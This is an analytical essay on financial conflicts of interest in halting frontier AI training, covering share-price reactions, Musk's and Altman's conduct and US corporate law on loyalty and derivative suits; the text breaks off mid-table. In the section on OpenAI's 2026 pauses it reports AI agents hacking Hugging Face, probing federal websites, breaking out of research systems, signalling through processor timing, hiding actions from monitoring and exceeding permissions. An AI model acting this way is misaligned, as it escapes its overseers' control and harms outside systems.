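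Alphabet's share price is a poor test of diversion because Alphabet is Anthropic's supplier and part-owner as well as its rival. It also owns about 4 percent of SpaceX, according to Investing.com. A slowdown at Anthropic would help one part of Alphabet and hurt another, and the share price would reflect only the net effect.

Some analysts doubted that a slowdown would happen. Luria said the developers would not really be slowing down until they announced a moratorium on training. Asianet Newsable reported that Giuseppe Sette of Reflexivity expected no major slowdown while China was in the race.

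These doubts affect how to interpret the size of the falls, because a share price reflects the chance of an event as well as its effect. If investors thought the weekend's statements had raised the chance of a real joint slowdown by 10 percentage points, Nvidia's abnormal fall of 2.4 percent would imply a fall of about 24 percent if the slowdown became certain. If they thought the chance had risen by only 5 points, the implied fall would be 48 percent. Investors' actual estimates are unknown, but an actual joint pause could lower share prices by many times as much as they fell on 14 September.

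### December: bad news about OpenAI without a pause

On the evening of 3 December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled at about $50 billion, nearly 20 percent below its target for the quarter. The stall had nothing to do with safety, but it is a useful comparison because a long pause would also leave OpenAI selling less than planned, and because Anthropic, which had no share price in the summer, had one by December.

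Suppliers with close ties to OpenAI lost the most. CoreWeave fell 12.2 percent on 4 December and Oracle 9.5 percent, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. Nvidia lost 7.8 percent, but it had other problems. A reporter at the news site Semafor said that Nvidia had delayed its quarterly report, and its chief executive had just faced hostile questions in the Senate. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* listed the late report first among the day's causes and OpenAI's revenue lower down.

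Overnight trading helps to separate the effect of the OpenAI news from that of later news. By 2:30 a.m. in New York, CoreWeave had already lost 7.1 percent and Oracle 4.7 percent, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), from the German investment site aktiencheck. These losses came hours before the government published weak jobs figures, and apparently before the report about Nvidia's filing. So well over half of CoreWeave's eventual loss, and about half of Oracle's, came when OpenAI was the main news.

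Alphabet was also down 2.5 percent overnight, more than Microsoft, even though Alphabet competes with OpenAI and Microsoft owns about a quarter of it. The aktiencheck article concluded that investors were marking down AI investment as a whole, without separating winners from losers. Anthropic's shares, down 3.2 percent at about the same time, seemed at first to support this.

Anthropic closed up 4.1 percent at a record $126. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), on the same site, now reported a clear split, in which companies that depended on OpenAI had lost and Anthropic had gained. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted by Kiplinger, likewise thought demand had probably shifted from one developer to the other rather than collapsed.

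Expected buying by index funds may also explain the rise. After trading ended on 3 December, investors learned that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100, which meant that funds tracking the index would have to buy its shares. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expected them to buy more than $12 billion worth. The shares Anthropic had sold in its listing for $81.3 billion were worth about $123 billion at the new price, so the funds would need to buy roughly a tenth of that number of shares. Demand on that scale could easily raise the price by 4 percent.

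The order of events gives some idea of how much each piece of news moved the price. Anthropic rose from $121.04 to $125.25 in overnight trading on the index news, fell to $115.11 on the OpenAI report, and recovered to $126 the next day. It gained 4.1 percent overall but only 0.6 percent from the overnight peak, which was still better than the S&P 500's 1.5 percent loss that day. Overnight trading is thin, so the peak may not be a reliable starting point.

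These figures give a very rough estimate of diversion. At Anthropic's market value of about $1.66 trillion, the full day's rise was worth $65 billion, and the rise from the overnight peak about $10 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reported that OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the revenue report cut that valuation by a tenth, OpenAI lost $125 billion, and diversion to Anthropic was between 8 and 52 percent. The tenth is a guess because OpenAI has no share price from which to measure its loss, a problem that affects every one of these events.

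### Diversion, or less demand for everyone?

The price moves offer some evidence both that investors expected the industry to buy less and that they expected rivals to gain. Suppliers' shares fell in June, September and December, which is consistent with lower expected spending across the industry. If customers had only been moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, Nvidia would have lost little, because Anthropic also needs chips. The evidence that rivals gain is limited to Anthropic's rise in December and the gains of Alphabet and Meta in September, all of which have other explanations.

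Software share prices suggest that investors in December expected customers to move between AI developers, not AI progress to slow. Software shares jumped in June and September, when the news suggested that AI might advance more slowly. In December, Salesforce fell 1.45 percent, about as much as the market, and SAP rose 1.1 percent, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Dec. 4* (2026). Companies that fear being replaced by AI gain little if Anthropic takes OpenAI's customers. However, this evidence is weak because it covers only two companies on one day.

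Suppliers' share prices moved much more on talk of a joint slowdown than on OpenAI's actual pauses, which fits the theory that suppliers suffer most when every developer stops. But the events also differed in length and timing. OpenAI's completed pauses lasted about two weeks each, and investors learned of the August one after it had ended. The slowdown Amodei proposed was still to come and had no end date. A long halt by OpenAI alone might have frightened investors just as much, but no leading developer has yet announced a long halt on its own.

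The listed companies associated with Altman provide very little evidence. He has sold his Reddit shares, and his Cerebras stake is worth only about $20 million. Cerebras shares also fell sharply on 13 August after disappointing revenue, according to Ubirata Online's *Tech Benchmark Closes Up 0.81% at 26,803.03* (2026), so their price a few days later would have been hard to interpret. Oklo, the nuclear company he used to chair, is closer to his main interest, Helion.

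Helion is not listed, but the power companies that fell on 14 September lost between 5.4 and 8 percent. A similar fall in Helion's value would have cut Altman's stake, valued at $4.1 billion, by $220 million to $330 million. Helion might have fallen less, since it has no electricity to sell before 2028. The fall in power companies' shares fits the earlier estimate that a joint pause would hurt Altman more than a pause by OpenAI alone.

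Musk's losses were much larger. SpaceX's 2 percent fall on 14 September, just after he had supported a slowdown, cost him about $17 billion on paper. SpaceX fell another 4.85 percent on 4 December, which cost him roughly $40 billion. Investors apparently gave more weight to SpaceX's dependence on the AI boom, or just sold it along with other technology shares, even though that day's news seemed likely to help the company, whose Grok competes with OpenAI and which collects rent from Anthropic.

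In the earlier example, Musk gained about $2 billion when Anthropic stopped training and kept paying its rent. A fall of a quarter of one percent in SpaceX's share price would cancel that gain. The fall on 4 December was nearly twenty times as large, although the bad news was about a competitor.

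## What Musk and Altman have said and done about halting AI

SpaceX's shares fell on the first day of trading after Musk backed a slowdown, but he might still have expected to gain later if his rivals slowed and Grok did not. His conduct and Altman's since 2023 can be compared with what they would do if they acted only on their financial interests. Musk would urge competitors to stop, keep his own companies going and try not to lose a paying tenant. Altman would lose little if OpenAI paused alone and more if every developer did, so he would accept a unilateral pause fairly easily and be less willing to accept a joint one.

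### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify and that included every important developer, and wanted governments to impose one if the developers would not agree.

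Musk signed. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, and he did not announce the company until July.

The six-month pause would barely have slowed xAI. The company had no model yet, so it could have spent the time hiring, buying chips and training a first model up to the level of GPT-4 without breaking the terms. OpenAI would have had to hold back its next model. The pause would have ended in September, and the first version of Grok, which xAI released in November, was still weaker than GPT-4.

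Musk had also worried about AI for years before he owned an AI company. In 2014 he compared developing it to summoning a demon, and in 2015 he pledged $10 million to the institute that later published the letter. Many other signatories, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had no start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI. Musk said he founded xAI to build a safer version of AI, as someone might well do if they believed AI was dangerous and expected nobody to stop developing it. He later said he had known the letter would be futile and had signed it to put his view on record.

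Musk's silence about xAI is harder to reconcile with a sincere attempt to arrange a joint pause, because the other developers needed to know who was competing with them. But start-ups often keep quiet before they launch, so his silence is only modest evidence that he was thinking as a competitor.

The people who opposed the pause had interests too. Altman did not sign the letter, and said that April that it lacked technical detail about where to pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is serious, but it also suited his company, which would have had to stop.

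### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and given it about $38 million, and he argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the purpose of those gifts by building a business.

In November 2024 Musk asked the court to block OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company while the case went on, and to stop OpenAI from discouraging its investors from funding competitors such as xAI. The judge refused in March 2025 but offered an early trial. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, so by the time of the trial he wanted the court to undo it. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $134 billion in gains, which he proposed giving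 to OpenAI's nonprofit.

None of these orders would have required OpenAI to stop training, but they could have slowed the company down by making training harder to pay for. SoftBank, for example, could have cut a planned $40 billion funding round to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. A slowdown would have benefited a competitor that Musk owned.

When OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025, it accused him of acting in bad faith to slow the company down and take control of its technology for himself. That February, Musk, xAI and other investors had offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI had also published emails from 2017 in which Musk sought majority control of a for-profit version of the company.

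Some people without a rival company shared Musk's concern. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in the case arguing that the restructuring would encourage OpenAI to cut more corners on safety, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

Musk's offer to give the money to the nonprofit does not help to identify his motive, since he owns a competitor and gains from OpenAI's loss wherever the money goes. His treatment of xAI is more informative. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. By May 2024 it had dropped that status, less than three months after Musk first sued OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission. He evidently did not think an AI developer needed a legal duty to the public, though he may still have felt cheated over his donations.

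NDTV noted that a jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises or whether Musk had sued as a donor or a rival.

### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. This would amount to a unilateral pause. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

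Keeping this promise could transfer much of OpenAI's value to a competitor. Altman owns almost no shares, but Brockman, the staff and the investors could lose a great deal. OpenAI decides for itself whether another project is close enough and careful enough, and it has never announced that one qualifies.

The obvious candidate in 2026 is Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it in September as winning the race. But Altman said in November that he did not know whether Anthropic's approach was safe. As long as OpenAI's leaders don't know, they can reasonably say that the condition is not met.

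His answer may have been honest, because developers reveal little of their internal work to each other, but it is also convenient for OpenAI. Independent evaluators working inside both companies could make it harder to claim such ignorance, and Altman has agreed to admit them to OpenAI. The company announced in November that it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, according to TheWrap.

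In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This later policy does not strictly contradict the charter, because the charter concerns a careful competitor and the policy concerns a careless one. But a company that wants to keep developing AI has a reason to see its competitors as careless.

Altman and Brockman now favour shared limits over helping whichever company is ahead. In a proposal published on 30 November 2026, they wrote that they wanted many companies to succeed rather than just one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

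### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work twice within three months:

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and a new model, Astra, showed dangerous hacking ability | A research model gained limited internet access in September |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
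| Length | Two weeks, with no start date given | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| What resumed | The halted training, but not the largest planned run | Reinforcement learning and internal use, without live internet access |

OpenAI's written policy for such cases, the *Preparedness Framework*, labels a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. A model at that level needs sufficient safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI has not named who made the final decision to pause, but under this procedure Altman must have been involved.

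Fortune reported that work on customer products and some other research continued during the first pause. Altman was keen to release Astra. On 7 August, the day OpenAI said the model might be Critical, he wrote that it needed a little longer, "but hopefully not too long" (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). OpenAI later confirmed the Critical rating, judged its new safeguards good enough, and began releasing the model in September.

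OpenAI had several reasons besides safety to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause, and several safety leaders had already gone. About a week before the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had demanded that developers stop, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and buyers might have been wary of a company that had just lost control of its models.

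Sanders's letter probably did not cause the pause. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, when OpenAI announced the pause, it must have started by about 4 August, before he wrote. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes an earlier restriction. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access.

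OpenAI's competitors did not assure it that they would stop too. Four days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's caution with Meta's acceleration. OpenAI also diverted staff, and Brockman said it moved 25 percent of its production engineers to security work around August.

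The timing of the second pause is less clear. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* placed the decision hours after OpenAI admitted, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. But OpenAI later said it had resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, which would put the start on 20 September, five days before the admission. If OpenAI's own dates are right, bad publicity about the websites did not prompt the pause, although it may have prompted OpenAI to announce it.

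OpenAI used the pause in training to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. After OpenAI fixed these, it let training restart in an offline environment with stored copies of web pages. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reported that agents had also passed messages between isolated systems through tiny differences in processor timing.

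Outside evidence suggests that the danger was real. In October, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The groups had not checked OpenAI's repairs.

OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not stay within its permissions reliably enough. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). AI executives were due at the White House the next day, so it was a good moment to look responsible. But Altman was also due to address OpenAI's annual developer conference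 that day, where a company that cared only about sales would have wanted to show a new model.

A person with the same evidence and no money in the industry would quite probably have paused in both cases, so Altman's conduct passes the test for a conflicted decision. But the two pauses were short and threatened neither his job nor much of his fortune, so they are weak evidence of what he would do if stopping meant giving up OpenAI's place among the leaders for a year.

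### Who backed a slowdown in September

Amodei's essay of 12 September gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
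2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. People who endorsed Amodei's essay agreed that developers should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders check. They did not necessarily endorse a joint pause, since Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

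Altman agreed the same day and promised to let evaluators in too. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he also said developers do not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law. Musk also agreed, saying "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors.

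The critics suspected that the leaders wanted to protect their lead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called them a cartel. Luria, the analyst at D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were now big enough to shape regulation and use it to prevent competition. Karpf pointed out that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company led the race and prepared to list its shares.

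David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, argued that companies afraid of superintelligence could simply agree not to build it, without waiting for government rules. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to be powerless to stop, but a developer that stops alone makes most of the sacrifice and removes only part of the danger. A sincere person could therefore still insist on a joint arrangement, though a self-interested leader would also prefer one.

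Anthropic's conduct fits both accounts. In August it said it did not need to pause, and in September it asked everyone to slow down. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, Anthropic later disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. The delay is some evidence that Amodei was willing to accept some of the disadvantages of slowing down himself.

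### Musk's endorsement and Grok's training

Musk had reason to welcome a slowdown by other AI companies. In August he told the staff of Cursor, the coding company SpaceX had just bought, that xAI had "fallen behind", according to Pearl's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (2026), which drew on a report by The Information. If the leading companies slowed down and xAI did not, it would have time to catch up.

SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). In late July, Musk had said the model was four weeks away (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Open-Source Tesla, Starship Flight And More*). The launch was therefore about a month late, but the model was already three weeks overdue when Musk endorsed the essay, so the delay is not a sign that he slowed down in response.

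In the week after the essay, Musk wrote that a larger model, Grok 4.8, was about to finish its initial training and move on to reinforcement learning. On 24 September he said SpaceX would "keep accelerating", according to Asianet Newsable. The Los Angeles Times wrote that SpaceX executives had joined the call for some sort of pause, but quoted none of them. SpaceX made no reported commitment to match Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises on evaluators.

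Musk also said a slowdown might involve companies keeping new capabilities from the public, though research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would benefit his holdings because Anthropic and Google would keep renting SpaceX's chips for research, while Grok would face weaker competition for customers.

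His remark may just have been a realistic forecast. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks later, roughly as he described. Amodei's version of pacing also allows training to continue, so Musk did not break a promise by training Grok 4.8. A developer that is behind could also argue that it should slow down last, since the most capable models are the most dangerous.

"Keep accelerating" is still hard to reconcile with "Dario is right". If Musk had let evaluators in or lengthened Grok's schedule, he would have given something up for the position he endorsed. Musk's holdings were a better predictor of his conduct than Altman's were of his.

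### OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026

On the weekend of Amodei's essay, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, telling Fortune that it was an "ill-advised moment" to do so. He said this was because a private company could handle safety decisions more easily.

OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. A June report, published before the Hugging Face incident, said that financial pressure might delay the listing, so safety was probably not the only reason for waiting.

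Altman also told Vanity Fair on 11 September, the day before the essay, that OpenAI was "not in a rush" to go public, according to Dina. He therefore did not suddenly change course when Amodei called for caution. But OpenAI began its second pause only about a week after he ruled out the listing, and a pause is the kind of decision he said would be easier as a private company. Safety and money both favoured the decision, so we cannot tell from it which mattered more to him.

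### Altman's case for common rules

At a New York Times conference in November, Altman said "the race dynamic in the fog of war" was bad, meaning that developers race without knowing what the others are doing. He also said it would be very bad if developers treated the next four years like the last four.

Altman went further on 30 November, when he and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

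A company that has stopped alone has an interest in making its competitors stop next time. OpenAI also suggested the measure to use, *perplexity*, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI published its own progress on this measure, but outsiders cannot verify the figures, and InfoCom noted that the proposal left open how it would be enforced. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture some gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer that relied on such gains could make progress that its scores would not show.

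Altman's personal holdings give him little reason to make this proposal, but his position at OpenAI gives him a stronger one. In September, OpenAI said it would push for mandatory national safety rules and supported four California bills, on topics such as safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. OpenAI gives up more by backing binding rules than by praising caution, but a rule that limited its next training run would be a much better test of whether Altman meant the proposal.

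### Why a few episodes prove little

Musk's conduct fits his financial interests in all three episodes, the letter, the lawsuit and the September debate. If each episode had an even chance of fitting, all three would fit by chance one time in eight. Researchers usually want odds below one in twenty before they rule out chance, which would take five matches in a row. Even this calculation overstates the strength of the pattern, because the episodes are not independent. If Musk thinks OpenAI is dangerous, he is likely to oppose it each time.

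Musk's beliefs may also have led to his holdings, rather than the reverse. He says he started xAI because he distrusted the other developers. If that is true, his statements would match his financial interests even if money never influenced them. The episodes covered here are also a skewed sample, because public letters and lawsuits attract attention, while a decision to say nothing about a competitor's dangerous model leaves no record.

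Altman's known investments, by contrast, give him so little to gain or lose from a short pause at OpenAI that almost anything he did would be consistent with them.

Musk's motives may become clearer in early 2027, when SpaceX can give notice on Anthropic's computing leases. If he took the capacity back after a serious incident, as he has said he might, left the chips idle and lost billions in rent, greed would be a poor explanation. Greed would be a much better explanation if he gave notice when Grok needed the chips and nothing had gone wrong at Anthropic.

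## What the law and company boards can do about a conflicted halt

US company law requires directors and executives to be loyal to their own company and its shareholders. Musk owes Anthropic no such duty, so it could not sue him for disloyalty if he took back its computing power purely to help Grok. A Tesla or SpaceX shareholder can challenge a halt, or a refusal to halt, that served Musk's other holdings, but a competitor or a worried member of the public cannot.

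### Loyalty, and how courts test it

The *duty of loyalty* requires directors, officers and controlling shareholders to put the company's interests ahead of their own when they act for it. It includes a rule against taking the company's business opportunities for themselves. The rule covers an opportunity if the company could afford it, it fits the company's line of business, and taking it would put the leader's interests in conflict with the company's. In the leading case, Charles Guth, who was president of the sweet-shop chain Loft in the 1930s, bought into Pepsi-Cola for himself and used Loft's money and staff to build it up. In 1939 the Delaware Supreme Court awarded his Pepsi shares to Loft.

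The standard a court uses to review a company's decision often decides the case. Courts judge most decisions under the *business judgment rule*. They presume that the directors were honest and informed, and they don't second-guess a decision even if it lost a lot of money. When a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest, courts may instead apply a test called *entire fairness*, under which the defendants usually have to prove that both the process and the price were fair.

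In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, the fairness test applies only if the controller got a material benefit that other shareholders did not share in proportion. A speculative benefit is not enough. In a case about companies that move to another state, shareholders objected that such a move would protect insiders from future lawsuits, but the Delaware Supreme Court found this benefit too uncertain to count, according to the law firm Morris James (2026).

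A pause could give an executive a benefit that other shareholders don't share. In the earlier example of a halt at Tesla, Musk gained overall if SpaceX gained half of what Tesla lost, but not if it gained only a tenth. Nobody knows on the day of the decision how much SpaceX will gain, so a judge could easily call the benefit speculative and defer to the board.

Even if the fairness test did apply, a court would usually be unable to assess whether the price was fair, because a decision to pause usually has no counterparty or price. In a deal, the court can ask experts what the thing was worth. Suppose a halt would cost a company $10 billion and prevent a possible accident that would cost it $500 billion. The halt benefits shareholders financially if the chance of the accident is above 2 percent. One executive might sincerely estimate that chance at 3 percent and another at 1 percent. A judge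 who cannot determine which estimate is right can only look at the process: who decided, what they knew, and whether those with conflicts stayed out.

A refusal to pause is even harder to challenge, because often nothing has visibly happened. The nearest precedent is Boeing, whose 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue the directors for failing to oversee safety. The directors had no regular way to hear about safety problems, and they kept the plane flying after the first crash. The case settled for $237.5 million. But shareholders in such a case must show bad faith, not just a wrong decision. The Boeing suit also came after the crashes, and a similar suit could stop a dangerous AI model beforehand only by making directors fear being sued.

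### SolarCity

Tesla's purchase of SolarCity in 2016 shows how much a price can matter. Tesla paid about $2.6 billion in shares for SolarCity, a rooftop solar installer that was short of cash. Musk's cousins had founded SolarCity, and he owned about 22 percent of each company, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). Because his stakes were equal, any overpayment would have cost him as much at Tesla as it earned him at SolarCity, so he had little to gain from a high price alone. Tesla shareholders complained that he had used the company to rescue an investment that might otherwise have failed.

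The shareholders argued that Musk, despite his minority stake, controlled Tesla through his ties to directors and his domineering style. Tesla's other directors settled for $60 million, but Musk went to trial and won in 2022. The judge, Joseph Slights, assumed for the sake of argument that Musk controlled Tesla and applied the full fairness test.

Slights found flaws in the process. Musk had been more involved than someone with his conflict should have been, talking to Tesla's bankers and pressing the board to act, and the board had never set up an independent committee. But Slights found the price fair. SolarCity's shares were publicly traded, and Tesla's board cut its offer after its bankers examined SolarCity's accounts and found how short of cash the company was. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

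So the evidence about price made up for a poor process. A board that mishandled a halt would have no such evidence, but shareholders suing it would find it just as hard to prove what the halt had cost them.

### The suit over xAI

On 13 June 2024 the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and other Tesla shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware. They brought a *derivative suit*, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money they win goes to the company. Their complaint called it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start a competing company and divert talent and resources to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024). KJK's *Cleveland Retirement Fund Sues Elon Musk for Stealing AI Assets From Tesla* (2024) lists the main allegations:

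- xAI hired at least eleven engineers away from Tesla.
- Musk sent $500 million of scarce Nvidia chips to xAI and X that had been meant for Tesla.
- xAI used Tesla's data to train its models without paying for it.

Musk had said a few days earlier that Tesla had nowhere to install the chips and that they would have sat in a warehouse. If that was true, Tesla may have lost little by giving them up.

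This case comes closest so far to a conflicted halt. Losing chips and engineers slows a company down, much as an order to stop part of its work would. But the shareholders can point to what moved, because chips have a price and engineers have employment records. If Musk had instead told Tesla's staff to drop a project, and xAI had later built the same thing with its own people, the shareholders would have had far less evidence to show a judge.

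No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true, because the two sides are still arguing about where to hear the case. On the day the fund sued, Tesla's shareholders voted to reincorporate the company in Texas and approved a bylaw that sends derivative suits there, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Tesla’s Texas Forum Bylaw*. In April 2026 the Delaware judge Bonnie David dismissed the case along with two others. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026) reported that she said she would not second-guess the forum Tesla's shareholders had chosen.

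The shareholders appealed in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). In September, they were still asking the Delaware Supreme Court to keep the cases in the state, according to Corso's *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State* (2026).

### What Texas changed

The choice of court matters because Texas rewrote its company law in 2025. A listed Texas company may now bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than 3 percent of its shares, alone or as a group. Tesla adopted that limit the same year, and SpaceX adopted it when it listed. At October's share prices, 3 percent of Tesla was worth about $45 billion and 3 percent of SpaceX about $60 billion. The Rhode Island state pension fund, one of the lead plaintiffs in the Delaware litigation, has less than $45 billion in total investments.

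A Texas ruling of 2 October 2026 makes it less likely that the pension funds can escape the limit for things Musk did while Tesla was still a Delaware company. A judge of the Texas Business Court dismissed a suit against the directors of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and held that Texas law decides who may sue on behalf of a company that has moved to Texas, even over conduct before the move, according to Cooper, Hanft and Talarides (2026), in *Coinbase Ruling Showcases A Texas Reincorporation Benefit*. Higher courts may still disagree.

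Shareholders who do reach 3 percent must then overcome a strong legal presumption. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Texas courts must presume that a director or officer acted in good faith and in the company's interests when "taking or declining to take any action". To win, the shareholders must rebut that presumption and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's powers. Because the presumption covers declining to act, a refusal to pause gets the same protection as a pause. An executive who refused because stopping would have hurt his other company might be disloyal, but the shareholders would have to prove something close to deliberate wrongdoing.

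SpaceX went further in its charter and bylaws. Musk may own and run businesses that compete with SpaceX, and the company gives up its claim to any opportunity that comes his way unless someone offers it to him expressly and solely as a SpaceX director or employee. Guth would have been much safer under these terms. Delaware also lets companies give up such claims (Ervine, 2026, *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*). SpaceX shareholders must also bring their claims in the Texas Business Court or, if that court cannot hear them, usually in arbitration. They cannot have a jury or bring a class action.

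SpaceX told investors that Musk's interests might conflict with theirs, and that he might direct opportunities to his other companies. It named Tesla as a partner in two AI-related projects, the Terafab chip project and Macrohard. The companies had not settled the financial terms or intellectual property rights for either project. If Tesla stopped work on one before they agreed who owned the results, SpaceX might be able to carry on with those results at no cost.

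Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, distinguish Musk's ability to make SpaceX more valuable from his power to divide that value between himself and everyone else, which investors tend to confuse. An investor may believe he is the best person to run the company and still worry about how he will use that power. Ordinary company law exists largely to limit how controllers divide value, but Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that SpaceX's terms free Musk from many of those limits. Before the listing, large public pension funds in California and New York made a similar complaint, calling SpaceX's governance structure the most management-friendly that a company of its size had ever brought to US markets, according to Occhino (2026), in *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’*.

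Alphabet, an outside shareholder with about 4 percent of SpaceX, could probably meet the company's 3 percent minimum alone. But Alphabet is also SpaceX's rival and customer, so a judge might question its motives for suing.

Delaware has also made such suits harder. In the case over Musk's 2018 pay, the trial judge found that he controlled Tesla with only 21.9 percent of the votes, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Total Rescission of Musk Pay*. In December 2025 the state's Supreme Court restored the award, ruling that cancelling it was the wrong remedy. The justices disagreed about whether he had done anything wrong and left that question open, as Morris James explains. By then, Delaware's legislature had passed a stricter definition of a controller, which requires at least a third of the votes. The Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026, according to Bloomberg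 Law's *Ruling Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Power Shift* (2026). Musk, with about a fifth of Tesla's votes, would no longer count as its controller.

Delaware law still makes it much easier for shareholders to sue a company they think is ignoring the public. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and anyone with $2 million of shares in a listed company of this kind can sue to enforce its directors' duty to the public. The directors would usually win if they were informed and had no personal interest in the decision, but the shareholders could get to court with shares worth about one thirty-thousandth of what they would need at SpaceX.

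### The proposed merger of Tesla and SpaceX

Merging two companies is the simplest way to end a conflict of interest between them. In October 2026 Musk confirmed that Tesla and SpaceX had each set up a *special committee*, a group of directors whom the board judges independent, to consider a merger. Together the companies were worth about $3.5 trillion. By 3 December the committees had not agreed on terms.

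The two committees have five members between them:

| Company | Member | Background |
|---|---|---|
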